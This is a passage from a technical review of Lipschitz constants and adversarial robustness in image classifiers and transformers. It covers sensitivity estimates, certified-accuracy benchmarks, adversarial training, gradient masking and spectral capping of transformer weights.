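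Sampling is also slow. ImageNet has about 1.2 million training images, and the Jacobian for each one has 1,000 rows and 150,528 columns. Khromov and Singh calculate that one estimate on the full set takes almost as much computation as training the network. They therefore used 200,000 images for ResNet50, a standard image classifier. They checked the likely error on the smaller ResNet18. Random subsets of 200,000 images gave an average estimate of 249, which is 10.5% below the value for the whole training set, and subsets of 50,000 gave 221, which is 21% below.

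### How far the estimates lie apart

Khromov and Singh first compared the estimates on a problem small enough to check. They trained a network on 45 points in a plane, from three overlapping classes, until it classified every point correctly. The largest Jacobian norm at the training points was 135.8, and the product bound was 389.1. A search over a million points covering the plane found a maximum norm of 144.2, 6% above the largest at the training points. The network was steepest at its decision boundaries, and some training points lay close to them.

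Such a search is possible only in very few dimensions. A million points make a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 in a plane, but an equally fine grid over inputs of 40 numbers would need 10¹²⁰ points.

For ResNet50, the product bound was about 10²⁷ before training. By the end of training it was roughly 40 orders of magnitude above the sampled estimate, far too high to certify any useful radius. To check whether the sampled estimate was much too low, Khromov and Singh took the 1,000 images at which ResNet18 was steepest and blended them in pairs. The Jacobian norms at the blends were higher than at ordinary images, but by less than a factor of two. Other networks gave similar results on noisy inputs and adversarial examples.

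They conclude that the sampled value is close to the true maximum on realistic inputs. This is plausible, but none of these tests searched directly for the steepest point. Vision transformers, which apply attention to patches of an image, have no product bound because attention has no global Lipschitz constant, so only the sampled estimate is available for them.

### Sensitivity grows during training

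Khromov and Singh trained networks with one hidden layer on MNIST1D, a set of 4,000 short signals in ten classes. With 256 hidden units, the sampled estimate of the Lipschitz constant grew 63-fold during training and the product bound grew 66-fold. With 65,536 units, the estimate grew 40-fold and the bound 10-fold.

According to trends fitted to the last third of training, the sampled estimate for ResNet50 rose by about 22% between epochs 60 and 90, while the product bound rose about 19-fold. The product bound is therefore a poor guide to changes in the network's actual sensitivity.

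One cause of the growth is cross-entropy, which approaches zero only if an ordinary network's Lipschitz constant grows without limit. But Khromov and Singh also found growth with squared error, which gives the outputs fixed targets. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (Luo, 2025) identifies the randomness of training as another cause. Each update uses a small random batch of examples, which adds random changes to the weights on top of the average gradient step. Even if these changes average to zero, they raise the spectral norm on average. For example, the matrix diag(1, 1) has a spectral norm of 1. Adding 0.1 to its first entry raises the norm to 1.1, while subtracting 0.1 leaves it at 1, so the average is 1.05.

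In Luo's experiments, this upward push was typically about a tenth as strong as the effect of the average gradient, but it persisted. The product bound of a five-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 was still rising after 344,370 updates, or 1,766 passes through the data. Luo's theory and measurements concern the product bound, and the ResNet50 figures show that a network's sensitivity can grow much more slowly than this bound.

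### Width, depth and label noise

Making a network wider first raises its sensitivity and then lowers it. The table shows Khromov and Singh's results for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, from one training run per width. The last column gives the same measurement after an attack moved each training image by up to 0.5 in the l2 norm.

| Channels in first layer | Parameters | Largest Jacobian norm, training images | Largest Jacobian norm, attacked images |
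|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9,985 | 148 | 140 |
| 7 | 19,271 | 634 | 658 |
| 10 | 38,870 | 756 | 739 |
| 20 | 153,340 | 172 | 173 |
| 30 | 343,410 | 124 | 129 |
| 40 | 609,080 | 106 | 102 |

On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, sensitivity peaks near the width at which a network has about one parameter per image. Such a network can only just fit the data, and the fit is irregular. Larger networks can fit the same data in many ways, and training tends to find smoother ones. The test loss often peaks at the same width, a pattern known as double descent. Khromov and Singh found matching peaks in sensitivity for fully connected networks and vision transformers. The decline in sensitivity at large widths agrees with the law of robustness, under which a smooth fit to noisy labels takes many more parameters than one that need not be smooth.

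Before training, the sampled estimate for fully connected networks with 64 units per layer fell as depth increased. After training, it grew roughly with the square of the depth in networks with two or more hidden layers.

A formula in *Estimating Neural Network Robustness via Lipschitz Constant and Architecture Sensitivity* (Abuduweili and Liu, 2024) suggests why. Abuduweili and Liu treat the Jacobian as a random matrix and find that each extra layer multiplies the expected Lipschitz constant by αq, where α is the scale of the weights (1 at standard initialisation) and q depends on the activation (1/2 for the ReLU in their derivation). Extra layers therefore make a newly initialised ReLU network smoother, but make it steeper once training has raised α above 2. The formula assumes that trained weights still behave like random ones, and Abuduweili and Liu leave testing this assumption to later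 work. The formula also has no term for the amount of training data, so it cannot reproduce the peak in the table.

Khromov and Singh found a similar rise and fall in sensitivity when they shuffled between 0% and 100% of the CIFAR-10 labels and trained networks of 15 widths on each version. Sensitivity rose with the noise for as long as the network could fit the wrong labels, and then fell. In the extreme case they use to explain the fall, the labels 1 and −1 are completely random and the network is too small to memorise them. Its best output is then 0 everywhere, which gives a Lipschitz constant of zero. The wider networks could still fit random labels, and the widest did so more smoothly than narrower ones.

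### Whether the smoother networks are more robust

Abuduweili and Liu report that wider networks, shallower networks and networks with less variable weights are more robust. This fits the idea that smoothness improves robustness, but each comparison changes the architecture or the weights along with the smoothness. Khromov and Singh found that networks were more sensitive when trained on more data, and when trained with Adam, a popular training algorithm, rather than plain gradient descent. A correlation across networks that differ in these ways cannot show which difference made them robust.

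The correlation between sensitivity and test loss is also limited because test loss measures errors only on unmodified inputs. Both quantities may peak at the same width because a network that can barely fit its data is both steep and inaccurate. Testing whether sensitivity itself raises test loss requires experiments that change the smoothness and hold everything else fixed.

The margins can grow along with the Lipschitz constant during training, so the constant's 63-fold growth does not mean that the network became 63 times easier to fool.

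The estimate also depends on which output is measured. Khromov and Singh's estimate shrank greatly when they measured the softmax probabilities instead of the scores. Nair (2025) proves in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* that the softmax at least halves any change in the scores, and for a confident prediction it shrinks small changes much more. With two labels, its local constant is 0.5 when they are tied, but only about 0.02 when one has a probability of 99%. A classifier therefore looks much smoother in its probabilities than in its scores, although its labels are equally easy to change.

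Two networks with the same largest Jacobian norm can differ widely in how many images an attacker can exploit, and so in robust accuracy, because the largest norm comes from a single input. In ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, most images had low norms and a few had very high ones.

### Flat regions in language models

Researchers have studied sensitivity inside language models. These models use the transformer architecture, which keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token (a word or part of a word). Each layer adds its result to this list, and the list's contents at a given layer are the token's activation.

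In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) ran models on two prompts and recorded the last token's activation after the first layer. They then reran the first prompt, replacing that activation with a mixture of the two that shifted from the first to the second in 50 steps, and measured how far the final layer's output moved. If the model were equally sensitive everywhere, this distance would rise in a straight line.

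For two prompts that began "The house at the end of the street was" and ended with "very" or "in", the output hardly changed at first, then jumped and levelled off. For "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed nearly linearly. Janiak and colleagues repeated the test on 1,000 pairs of unrelated passages, using models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The change was nearly linear in untrained models, and the jumps became sharper with training and model size.

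They suggest that the flat regions correspond to differences in meaning. But in their examples, the pairs with no sharp jump were mostly unrelated passages that ended in the same word or punctuation mark, so the regions may reflect the last token more than the meaning of the text.

The flat regions make the boundaries steeper. The average slope between two activations is the difference between their outputs divided by the distance between them. If the output barely changes along 80% of the path, the remaining 20% must be about five times as steep as the average. Low sensitivity around real activations is therefore not evidence of a low Lipschitz constant. A strict enough limit on the constant would spread the change over more of the path and shrink the flat regions.

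Sensitivity also depends on the direction of the change. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, rotated early activations in six models and measured the effect near the output. They found flat regions in all six, including a Gemma model, although Janiak and colleagues had named Gemma as an exception. By one measure, the change in predicted probabilities, the most sensitive directions had about 70 times the effect of the least sensitive. A test with random noise can easily miss the most sensitive directions.

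Some of the sensitive directions correspond to concepts. To find one for gender, for example, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim averaged the difference in activations between sentences such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They modelled the effect of a change with components a and b along two directions as a function of

w₁|a|ᵖ + w₂|b|ᵖ,

where w₁ and w₂ are the sensitivities to each direction. If p is 2, the model has no special sensitivity to these two directions over mixtures of them. They measured a p of about 2 for random directions and about 2.3 for concepts. The difference appeared in all six models but is small: with equal weights and p = 2.3, an even mixture of two concepts must be only 5% longer than a change along one of them to have the same effect.

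The choice of perturbations for comparison can change the conclusion. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) describes an experiment in which Gurnee replaced a model's activations with approximate reconstructions. This changed the model's predictions more than random perturbations of the same length did. Lee and Heimersheim later found that the effect was not unusually large compared with that of more realistic perturbations.

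Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, compared real activations with synthetic ones that had the same averages and similar variation. They moved along a circle through two activations and measured how fast a later layer's output changed. The speed usually peaked between two real activations, while two synthetic ones typically shared a single flat region. The height of the peak distinguished real pairs from synthetic pairs with a score of 0.938 to 0.996 in the Llama, OLMo and Qwen models they tested, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Sampling even statistically realistic synthetic activations would therefore miss many of the steep boundaries between real ones.

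## Experiments on image classifiers

Testing whether smoothness itself makes a network robust means changing the smoothness and keeping the rest as equal as possible, because networks that differ in smoothness usually differ in other ways too. Image classifiers are the usual test case because standard datasets and attacks exist for them.

### Changing only the bound

In *LiST*, Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet-18, a standard small image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with Lipschitz bounds from 1 to 128. They measured certified robust accuracy at an l2 radius of 36/255 (0.141). They also attacked each network with AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, using l2 changes of up to 0.5. The figures are percentages averaged over three training runs.

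| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack, l2 0.5 | Certified, l2 0.141 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bound of 1 | 63.1 | 47.5 | 55.9 |
| Bound of 4 | 78.2 | 51.8 | 62.1 |
| Bound of 16 | 85.5 | 46.1 | 47.2 |
| Bound of 32 | 86.7 | 41.9 | 30.8 |
| Bound of 128 | 88.6 | 32.8 | 0.8 |
| No bound | 93.0 | 0.3 | – |
| No bound, adversarial training | 87.0 | 61.9 | – |

The attacks fooled the ordinary network on almost every image. The network with a Lipschitz bound of 128 had 32.8% accuracy under attack, even though that bound is too loose to prove much about robustness. The ordinary network has a somewhat different architecture, which may explain part of the difference. The bounded networks all share the same architecture, and tightening the bound from 128 to 4 raised their accuracy under attack by 19 percentage points and lowered their clean accuracy by 10.

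Tightening the bound further, from 4 to 1, lowered all three scores. An image counts as robustly classified only if its label is right, and with a bound of 1 the network misclassified more than a third of the clean images. With a low bound, training to minimise the loss favours wide margins over correct labels, as in the analysis by Béthune and colleagues, even though the bound does not exclude any decision boundary.

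The adversarially trained network was more accurate under attack than any of the Lipschitz-bounded networks. It had nearly the same clean accuracy as the network with a bound of 32, but its accuracy under attack was 20 points higher.

### Certified accuracy from 2021 to 2026

Certified scores on CIFAR-10 have risen considerably in five years. The figures below come from Hu and colleagues' comparison, and both radii are in the l2 norm. Some networks also trained on images from diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into pictures resembling their training data.

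| Network | Year | Parameters (millions) | Generated images | Clean | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley | 2021 | 21 | No | 74.6 | 61.4 | 32.1 |
| LOT | 2022 | 18 | No | 77.1 | 64.3 | 36.3 |
| AOL | 2022 | 136 | No | 71.6 | 64.0 | 49.0 |
| SLL | 2023 | 236 | No | 73.3 | 64.8 | 47.1 |
| LiResNet | 2024 | 83 | No | 81.0 | 69.8 | 42.9 |
| BRONet | 2025 | 68 | No | 81.6 | 70.6 | 42.5 |
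| LipNeXt | 2026 | 64 | No | 81.5 | 71.2 | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt | 2026 | 256 | No | 85.0 | 73.2 | 43.3 |
| BRONet | 2025 | 68 | Yes | 87.2 | 78.3 | 54.5 |
| LipNeXt | 2026 | 256 | Yes | 88.2 | 79.2 | 54.9 |
| LipNeXt | 2026 | 512 | Yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 55.8 |

The ranking depends on the radius. Without generated images, AOL has the highest certified accuracy at 108/255 but the lowest clean accuracy. The loss function alone can produce such differences. With the method of Chiron and colleagues, which adjusts the bound during training, raising the offset in the loss from 0 to 3 lowered clean accuracy from 86.6% to 76.9% and raised certified accuracy at 36/255 from 34.5% to 63.1%.

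Scores on ImageNet are much lower. A LipNeXt network with two billion parameters reached 57.0% clean accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy at radius 36/255. Hu and colleagues trained a separate network of the same size for radius 1, which reached 41.0% clean accuracy and 22.4% certified accuracy. LiResNet, the best earlier Lipschitz network in their comparison, reached 14.2% certified accuracy at that radius.

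All these certificates assume exact arithmetic, and rounding can make such certificates false, as Murray showed.

### Layer type, model size and training data

The networks in the table differ in layers, size, loss and training time, so their scores cannot show what caused the progress. Prach, Brau and colleagues (2024), in *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared*, tested seven types of layer with the same architecture, loss and optimiser, and trained each network for 24 hours on one A100 processor. They used four model sizes, from about 1.5 to 100 million parameters, and chose the learning rate and weight decay for each configuration from 16 trial runs. The table shows certified robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 36/255. The largest LOT network did not fit into memory.

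| Layer | Extra small | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC | 61.3 | 62.9 | 66.3 | 65.4 |
| CPL | 62.5 | 64.2 | 65.1 | 65.2 |
| LOT | 63.4 | 64.6 | 58.7 | – |
| SLL | 61.0 | 62.0 | 62.8 | 62.3 |
| AOL | 59.1 | 60.8 | 61.0 | 61.5 |
| BCOP | 58.5 | 59.3 | 60.5 | 61.5 |
| Cayley | 59.5 | 61.1 | 61.0 | 60.1 |

With each layer at its best size, the best and worst layers differed by about 5 points. No layer was best on every dataset. LOT scored highest on Tiny ImageNet, a set of scaled-down ImageNet pictures, and CPL scored highest on Imagenette, which has larger images in ten classes. Layers with a residual path (CPL, SLL and SOC) generally did better than the others. SOC and LOT were among the best even though both are relatively slow to train. But large models completed fewer epochs within the time limit, so the experiment probably understates the benefit of size.

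Layer type matters less in larger networks trained on generated images. Hu and colleagues list seven methods that all scored between 76.4% and 78.3% at 36/255 in networks of 59 to 83 million parameters. Cayley layers scored 77.7%, up from 61.4% in 2021, so most of the improvement since then must have come from something other than the layer type.

Adding generated images to the training data raised BRONet's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 70.6% to 78.3% with no increase in parameters. On ImageNet, BRONet with 86 million parameters and generated images reached 40.7% certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255. LipNeXt needed two billion parameters to do slightly better without generated images.

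Larger networks also achieve higher certified accuracy if there is enough data. On a subset of 400 ImageNet classes, widening a 32-layer LipNeXt network from about 64 million to a billion parameters raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Adding layers helped up to a depth of about 64. On CIFAR-10 without generated images, increasing the network from 64 to 256 million parameters raised certified accuracy by 2 points at radius 36/255 but lowered it by 2.6 points at radius 108/255. Even larger networks had higher clean accuracy but lower certified accuracy, which Hu and colleagues attribute to overfitting on a small dataset.

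### Why robust classification needs more data

Prach and Lampert measured the effect of data more directly in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*. They trained 1-Lipschitz networks on subsets of CIFAR-10 and ran proportionally more epochs on the smaller ones, so every network received the same computation. Each doubling of the training set added about 5 points of certified accuracy at 36/255, while more computation on the same data helped much less.

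The networks had enough capacity. Without data augmentation, a fully connected 1-Lipschitz network reached almost 100% certified accuracy on the training images even at radius 1, but did much worse on test images. The architecture did not prevent good generalisation, since the same design reached 93.2% clean accuracy with one loss function and 61.7% certified accuracy with another. When Prach replaced the usual activation with one that lacks a theoretical weakness of the original, robust performance barely improved.

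Prach and Lampert argue that ordinary classifiers can rely on faint patterns that robust classifiers must ignore. They prove that robust classifiers can therefore need vastly more data. In their example, each input is a list of d numbers. The first d − 1 are each 1 or −1 at random, and an arbitrary rule gives every combination a label of 1 or −1. The last number is the label multiplied by a tiny number δ.

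1. A classifier that reads the sign of the last number is always right and does not need the rule.
2. An attacker can set the last number to zero with a change of size δ, so a robust classifier has to use the rule.
3. The rule is arbitrary, so the training examples contain no information about combinations that are not among them.

When d = 23, there are about 4.2 million combinations, so a training set of 50,000 examples covers at most 1.2% of them. Every learning algorithm therefore has a robust accuracy below 51% when averaged over all rules, although a perfectly robust classifier exists.

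CIFAR-10 has a milder form of this problem. Prach and Lampert ranked the directions in image space by how much the images vary along them. Removing the 512 strongest directions left only about 2% of the variance, but an ordinary network still classified about 85% of test images correctly. The 16 strongest directions contain 72% of the variance, yet an ordinary network given only these reached about 43% accuracy. When they kept the 16 strongest directions and the weakest ones but removed those in between, ordinary training reached 86% accuracy and robust training only 35%.

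### Penalising the input gradient

Gradient penalties require less computation than adversarial training, but *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024) describes earlier studies of them as either inconclusive or weak on large datasets. The paper's own penalty is close to the older ones and adds up the absolute values of the loss's gradient with respect to the input, at unmodified training images only.

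They trained a Swin transformer, a type of vision transformer, on ImageNet with this penalty and compared it with adversarial training that used three attack steps per update. Both methods started from pretrained weights. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack at three l-infinity perturbation sizes.

| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
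| Gradient penalty | 77.8 | 72.0 | 66.2 | 51.6 |
| Adversarial training | 77.2 | 72.5 | 67.4 | 56.1 |

A stronger penalty raised the score at 4/255 to 52.5% but lowered clean accuracy by about 1.5 points. The penalty took 63% as much time per batch as adversarial training. Adversarial training used attacks of size 4/255, so its lead at the two smaller sizes might have been larger if it had used attacks of those sizes.

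This penalty worked when earlier ones had not largely because of the activation function. Finlay and Oberman had worried about the ReLU's kink, but Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured its effect. They replaced the ReLUs in a ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet-18, with GELUs, which follow nearly the same curve without a kink. The table shows clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack at l-infinity 4/255.

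| Training | Activation | Clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | ReLU | 16.9 | 6.8 |
| Gradient penalty | GELU | 60.3 | 30.0 |
| Adversarial training | ReLU | 59.5 | 31.6 |
| Adversarial training | GELU | 59.3 | 32.6 |

To reduce the penalty, training uses a derivative that measures how the slope at an image changes with the weights. A ReLU's slope is either 0 or 1. A small change in the weights usually leaves it the same, but if the change moves the kink past the image, the slope jumps. The derivative doesn't account for this jump, so an update that should lower the penalty may raise it. A GELU's slope changes gradually, which makes the derivative more reliable. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also found that training failed without an adaptive optimiser and a low initial learning rate.

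The direction of the gradient matters as well as its size. In another experiment, a network trained to line up the gradients of its scores with the edges in each image, with no penalty on gradient size, had 35.0% accuracy under attack at 4/255. All these results come from two architectures on one dataset, and none has a robustness certificate.

### Adversarial training as the rival

On CIFAR-10, the highest scores under attack come from adversarial training on generated images. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, reached 74.97% accuracy under AutoAttack with l-infinity perturbations of up to 8/255, and 95.76% on clean images. Under an attack of 40 gradient steps, a smaller version of their network reached 56.9% accuracy when trained only on the original images and 73.8% when trained with nine generated images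 for every original one.

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) estimated how much computation further progress would take. According to Brau and colleagues, the best network in the study reached 74% after training on 300 million generated images, which took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. The fitted trend levels off at about 90%, and closing the gap would take around 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times as many. The forecast extends the trend far beyond the data and assumes that methods do not improve, so it mainly shows that computation alone is an impractical way to close the gap.

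Scores for adversarial training and Lipschitz networks usually refer to different tests.

| Dataset | Network | Clean | Test | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt, 512 million parameters | 92.7 | Certified, l2 0.141 | 81.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt, 512 million parameters | 92.7 | Certified, l2 0.424 | 55.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | Vision transformer, adversarial training | 97.0 | Attacked, l2 0.5 | 86.1 |
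| CIFAR-10 | Vision transformer, adversarial training | 95.8 | Attacked, l-infinity 8/255 | 75.0 |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt, 2 billion parameters | 57.0 | Certified, l2 0.141 | 41.2 |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt, 2 billion parameters | 41.0 | Certified, l2 1 | 22.4 |
| ImageNet | Swin, gradient penalty | 77.8 | Attacked, l-infinity 4/255 | 51.6 |
| ImageNet | Swin, adversarial training | 77.2 | Attacked, l-infinity 4/255 | 56.1 |

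LipNeXt's 81.7% and the vision transformer's 75.0% are not directly comparable, because they use different norms and radii, and the first is a lower limit on robust accuracy while the second is an upper limit. The closest comparison is on CIFAR-10 in the l2 norm, where adversarial training scored 86.1% under attack at radius 0.5 and LipNeXt had a certified accuracy of 55.8% at radius 0.424. Part of this 30-point gap arises because certification underestimates robust accuracy. But Chiron and colleagues ran the same attack on both kinds of network and still found adversarial training well ahead, so the gap probably also reflects a real difference in robustness.

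### Hidden gradients and strong attacks

A network can withstand an attack without being robust. Attacks that follow the gradient of the loss can fail because that gradient is tiny, as happened with defensive distillation. Researchers call this gradient masking.

Even ordinary networks show the effect on a few images. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attacked an undefended ResNet-50 on 10,000 ImageNet images with ten gradient steps per image, and it still classified 0.25% of them correctly. The absolute values of the gradient summed to 0.03 on average for these images, compared with about 3,000 for the others. AutoAttack reduced the network's accuracy to zero. The ten-step attack also overestimated the robustness of an adversarially trained ResNet-50, which had 40.0% accuracy under that attack and 35.0% under AutoAttack.

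A penalty on the loss's gradient can encourage masking, because a network can lower the penalty by becoming more confident. Several tests can reveal this:

- An attack can reduce the margin directly instead of raising cross-entropy. The softmax then plays no part, so high confidence does not shrink the gradient.
- An attack can use only the network's outputs and search by trial and error, without any gradients.
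- The tester can keep increasing the attack size. Accuracy should fall to zero once the changes are large enough to replace the whole image, and if it doesn't, the attack is failing.

AutoAttack combines gradient-based attacks on several losses with an attack that uses only the model's outputs. The Swin transformer with the gradient penalty kept 51.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, and its accuracy fell towards zero as the attack size grew, so gradient masking is unlikely to explain the result. A stronger attack could still lower the score. Gradient masking cannot inflate certified scores, because they do not depend on any attack.

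Liang and Huang reported in 2021 that reducing the norms of a network's layers may not improve robustness either. Robustness depends on the margin relative to the Lipschitz constant, and a penalty on the weights can shrink both. Layer norms are also a poor measure of how steep the network is near real images, where adversarially trained networks are much flatter than ordinary ones. The average input gradient of the loss, again measured as a sum of absolute values, was about 37 for an adversarially trained Swin transformer and 3,892 for an ordinary one.

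### Other norms, blur and new data

Robustness in the l2 norm gives only a weak guarantee in l-infinity. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so an l2 radius of 36/255 covers a change of at most 0.65 brightness steps to every number at once. The usual l-infinity attack allows 8 steps, which would require an l2 radius of 1.74. On ImageNet, an l2 radius of 1 covers about 0.66 steps, and the usual attack allows 4. Even so, converting the l2 guarantees of randomised smoothing in this way has given state-of-the-art l-infinity certificates, according to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026). The low radii therefore reflect the difficulty of l-infinity certification in general. Adversarial training also targets a particular norm, and Wu, Song and colleagues report different networks for l2 and l-infinity.

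Blur, fog and changes in lighting mostly fall far outside the certified radii. Brightening a whole CIFAR-10 photograph by one step out of 255 is an l2 change of 0.22, which exceeds the standard radius of 0.141. Weather and blur often change many pixels by much more than one step. A smooth network may handle such changes well, but its certified accuracy is not evidence of this.

A certificate is valid for any input, including photographs from a new camera or place, but whether the certified label is right depends on how well the network generalises. Prach and Lampert's fully connected network was almost perfectly robust on its training images but much less robust on test images from the same dataset. Photographs from a different source are a harder test, and none of the benchmark scores above measures performance on them.

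## Experiments on transformers and language models

Brau and colleagues note that attention, unlike other standard layers, has no global Lipschitz constant. Researchers therefore have to change a transformer's architecture before they can constrain its weights to give it a Lipschitz bound, and Luo and colleagues still describe this as an open problem. Text adds a second difficulty because it is not obvious what counts as a small change to a sentence.

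### Why attention can be arbitrarily steep

Self-attention replaces each token's list of numbers with a weighted average over all tokens in the sequence. The weights are the softmax of the dot products between that token's list and the others. Unlike a convolution's weights, which are fixed after training, these weights depend on the input, so changing a token alters both the numbers being averaged and their weights.

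Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that this makes the Jacobian unbounded. In the simplest case, each token is a single number, and the weight that token i gives to token j is proportional to exp(xᵢxⱼ). If xᵢ is 0, all N tokens get the same weight, and the derivative of token i's output with respect to xᵢ is

Var(x₁, …, x_N) + 1/N.

For the tokens 0, 10 and −10, the first token's output is 0, and its derivative with respect to that token is 67. Raising the first token from 0 to 0.1 shifts most of the weight to the token at 10 and moves the output to about 5.8. If the other tokens are 100 and −100, the derivative is 6,667. The derivative has no upper limit because it grows with the variance of the tokens, which is unbounded.

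Most transformers normalise each token's list before attention by dividing it by its typical size. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, note that the normalised lists all lie on an ellipsoid, so attention has a finite Lipschitz bound on them. But dividing by a token's size magnifies differences between tokens close to zero. A small constant in the divisor limits this magnification, though the limit is high if the constant is tiny. Kim and colleagues add that a finite Lipschitz constant is of little use if it is very large.

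### Attention with a finite constant

Kim and colleagues replaced the dot product with a distance, so that tokens far from each other get almost no weight. In the example, the tokens at 10 and −10 get weights of about e⁻¹⁰⁰, and the slope at the first token falls from 67 to 1. Transformers normally multiply the two tokens in each comparison by different weight matrices, but the Lipschitz constant of this version is finite only if both matrices are the same. In the l-infinity norm, the bound on this constant grows with the logarithm of the sequence length.

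The experiments used character-level language modelling with a fixed learning rate, and the table shows the best test loss. For the last column, the attention output was also divided by its Lipschitz bound, so its Lipschitz constant is at most 1.

| Layers | Dot-product attention | Distance-based attention | Distance-based, constant at most 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.061 | 1.168 | 1.246 |
| 6 | 1.021 | 1.023 | 1.103 |
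| 10 | 1.025 | 1.019 | 1.072 |
| 12 | Training failed | 1.008 | 1.060 |
| 18 | Training failed | 1.034 | 1.031 |

The constraint costs accuracy in shallow networks, but makes deeper ones trainable.

Cosine attention, which Qi and colleagues (2023) use in *LipsFormer*, compares only the directions of two tokens. It has a finite constant if the weight matrices are bounded and a small constant ε prevents division by zero. LipsFormer also multiplies the output of each residual block by a factor α. If there are n blocks with a Lipschitz constant of at most κ each, and α is 1/n, the bound for the whole network is

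(1 + κ/n)ⁿ ≤ e^κ,

however deep the network is. For κ = 2 this is at most 7.4, whereas 24 ordinary residual blocks would allow 3²⁴, or about 280 billion.

This only helps if κ stays small, and LipsFormer does not constrain its weights during training. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, trained their own version of LipsFormer and calculated a Lipschitz bound of about 2 × 10¹²⁹. The bound is this large partly because the bound on each attention layer contains the factor 1/√ε, which is 1,000 for their ε of 10⁻⁶. LipsFormer's official code sets ε to zero, which may rule out any finite bound.

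### Capping the weights during training

Newhouse and colleagues set out to fix a transformer's bound before training and keep it there. They kept dot-product attention but made four changes:

- They divided the dot products by d, the length of the lists being compared, instead of the usual √d.
- With N residual connections, each one computes a weighted average, (1 − 1/N)·x + (1/N)·block(x), instead of a sum.
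- They divided the GELU by 1.1289, its steepest slope.
- They removed all normalisation layers.

They measured vectors by their root mean square, the l2 length divided by the square root of the number of entries. If all tokens and weight matrices have a norm of at most 1 on this scale, the Lipschitz bound does not grow with depth. Otherwise, attention's bound grows with the product of two activation norms.

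The choice of optimiser affects how easily one can limit the weights. AdamW, a standard optimiser for language models, puts no limit on the spectral norm of an update. Muon, a newer one, sets all singular values of each update to roughly the learning rate η, so a weight matrix's spectral norm can grow by at most about η per step. Ordinary weight decay, which multiplies the weights by 1 − λη at each step, then enforces a strict limit of 1/λ, the norm at which growth and decay balance. For λ = 0.1, this limit is 10.

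Newhouse and colleagues also developed spectral capping, which lowers the large singular values and leaves small ones almost unchanged. Their main version, the soft cap, applies two steps after every update:

1. Replace W by W − αWWᵀW.
2. Replace the result V by V + αVVᵀV.

Each step acts on all singular values at once, without computing them. With α = 0.1, a singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.499, 1 becomes 0.973 and 2 becomes 1.373. Spectral normalisation would shrink all three by the same factor. The algorithm sets α from the learning rate so that the cap cancels the largest growth one Muon update can cause. Newhouse and colleagues proved that the norm then never exceeds the chosen limit.

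The methods were compared in about 2,400 training runs on CIFAR-10 and on Shakespeare's text. Muon consistently reached lower losses and lower Lipschitz bounds than AdamW. Spectral normalisation and the soft cap gave the lowest loss for a given bound.

They also attacked two small fully connected CIFAR-10 networks, each with a clean accuracy of about 45%. The one trained with Muon and the soft cap had a Lipschitz bound of 15.2, and the one trained with AdamW and weight decay had 7,618.8. In the l2 norm these bounds are about 0.87 and 435, because the input has 3,072 numbers and the output has 10. On 2,000 test images, the network with the lower bound stayed accurate under larger l2 perturbations. The average probability it gave the correct label started lower but fell slowly, while the other network's fell sharply.

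This comparison is fairer than most because the two networks have equal clean accuracy. But they also differ in optimiser and learning rate, and 45% is a low score on CIFAR-10. The result is consistent with the ResNet-18 experiments, in which only the bound changed.

### A bound of 10²⁶⁴

Small transformers can be both smooth and accurate. On Shakespeare's text, a model with two million parameters and a Lipschitz bound below 2 predicted 60% of characters correctly. Its loss was 1.29, compared with 1.47 for a published baseline that was larger and trained for longer. However, the baseline was trained with AdamW and may not have been carefully tuned.

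Newhouse and colleagues then trained transformers with 145 million parameters on internet text. Accuracy here is the share of next tokens that the model predicts correctly.

| Model | Limit on weight norms | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens (billions) | Accuracy | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned baseline | None | None | 0.7 | 39.4% | 148,480 |
| Spectral normalisation | 1 | 10 | 0.7 | 21.2% | 14 |
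| Soft cap | 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 | 36.5% | 292 |
| Spectral normalisation | 8 | 10¹³⁴ | 0.7 | 36.2% | 103 |
| Spectral normalisation | 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 | 39.5% | 160 |

Matching the baseline required four times as much training text and a Lipschitz bound of 10²⁶⁴. In the models with spectral normalisation, the weight norms exceeded their limits by around 10% because the algorithm only estimates the norms.

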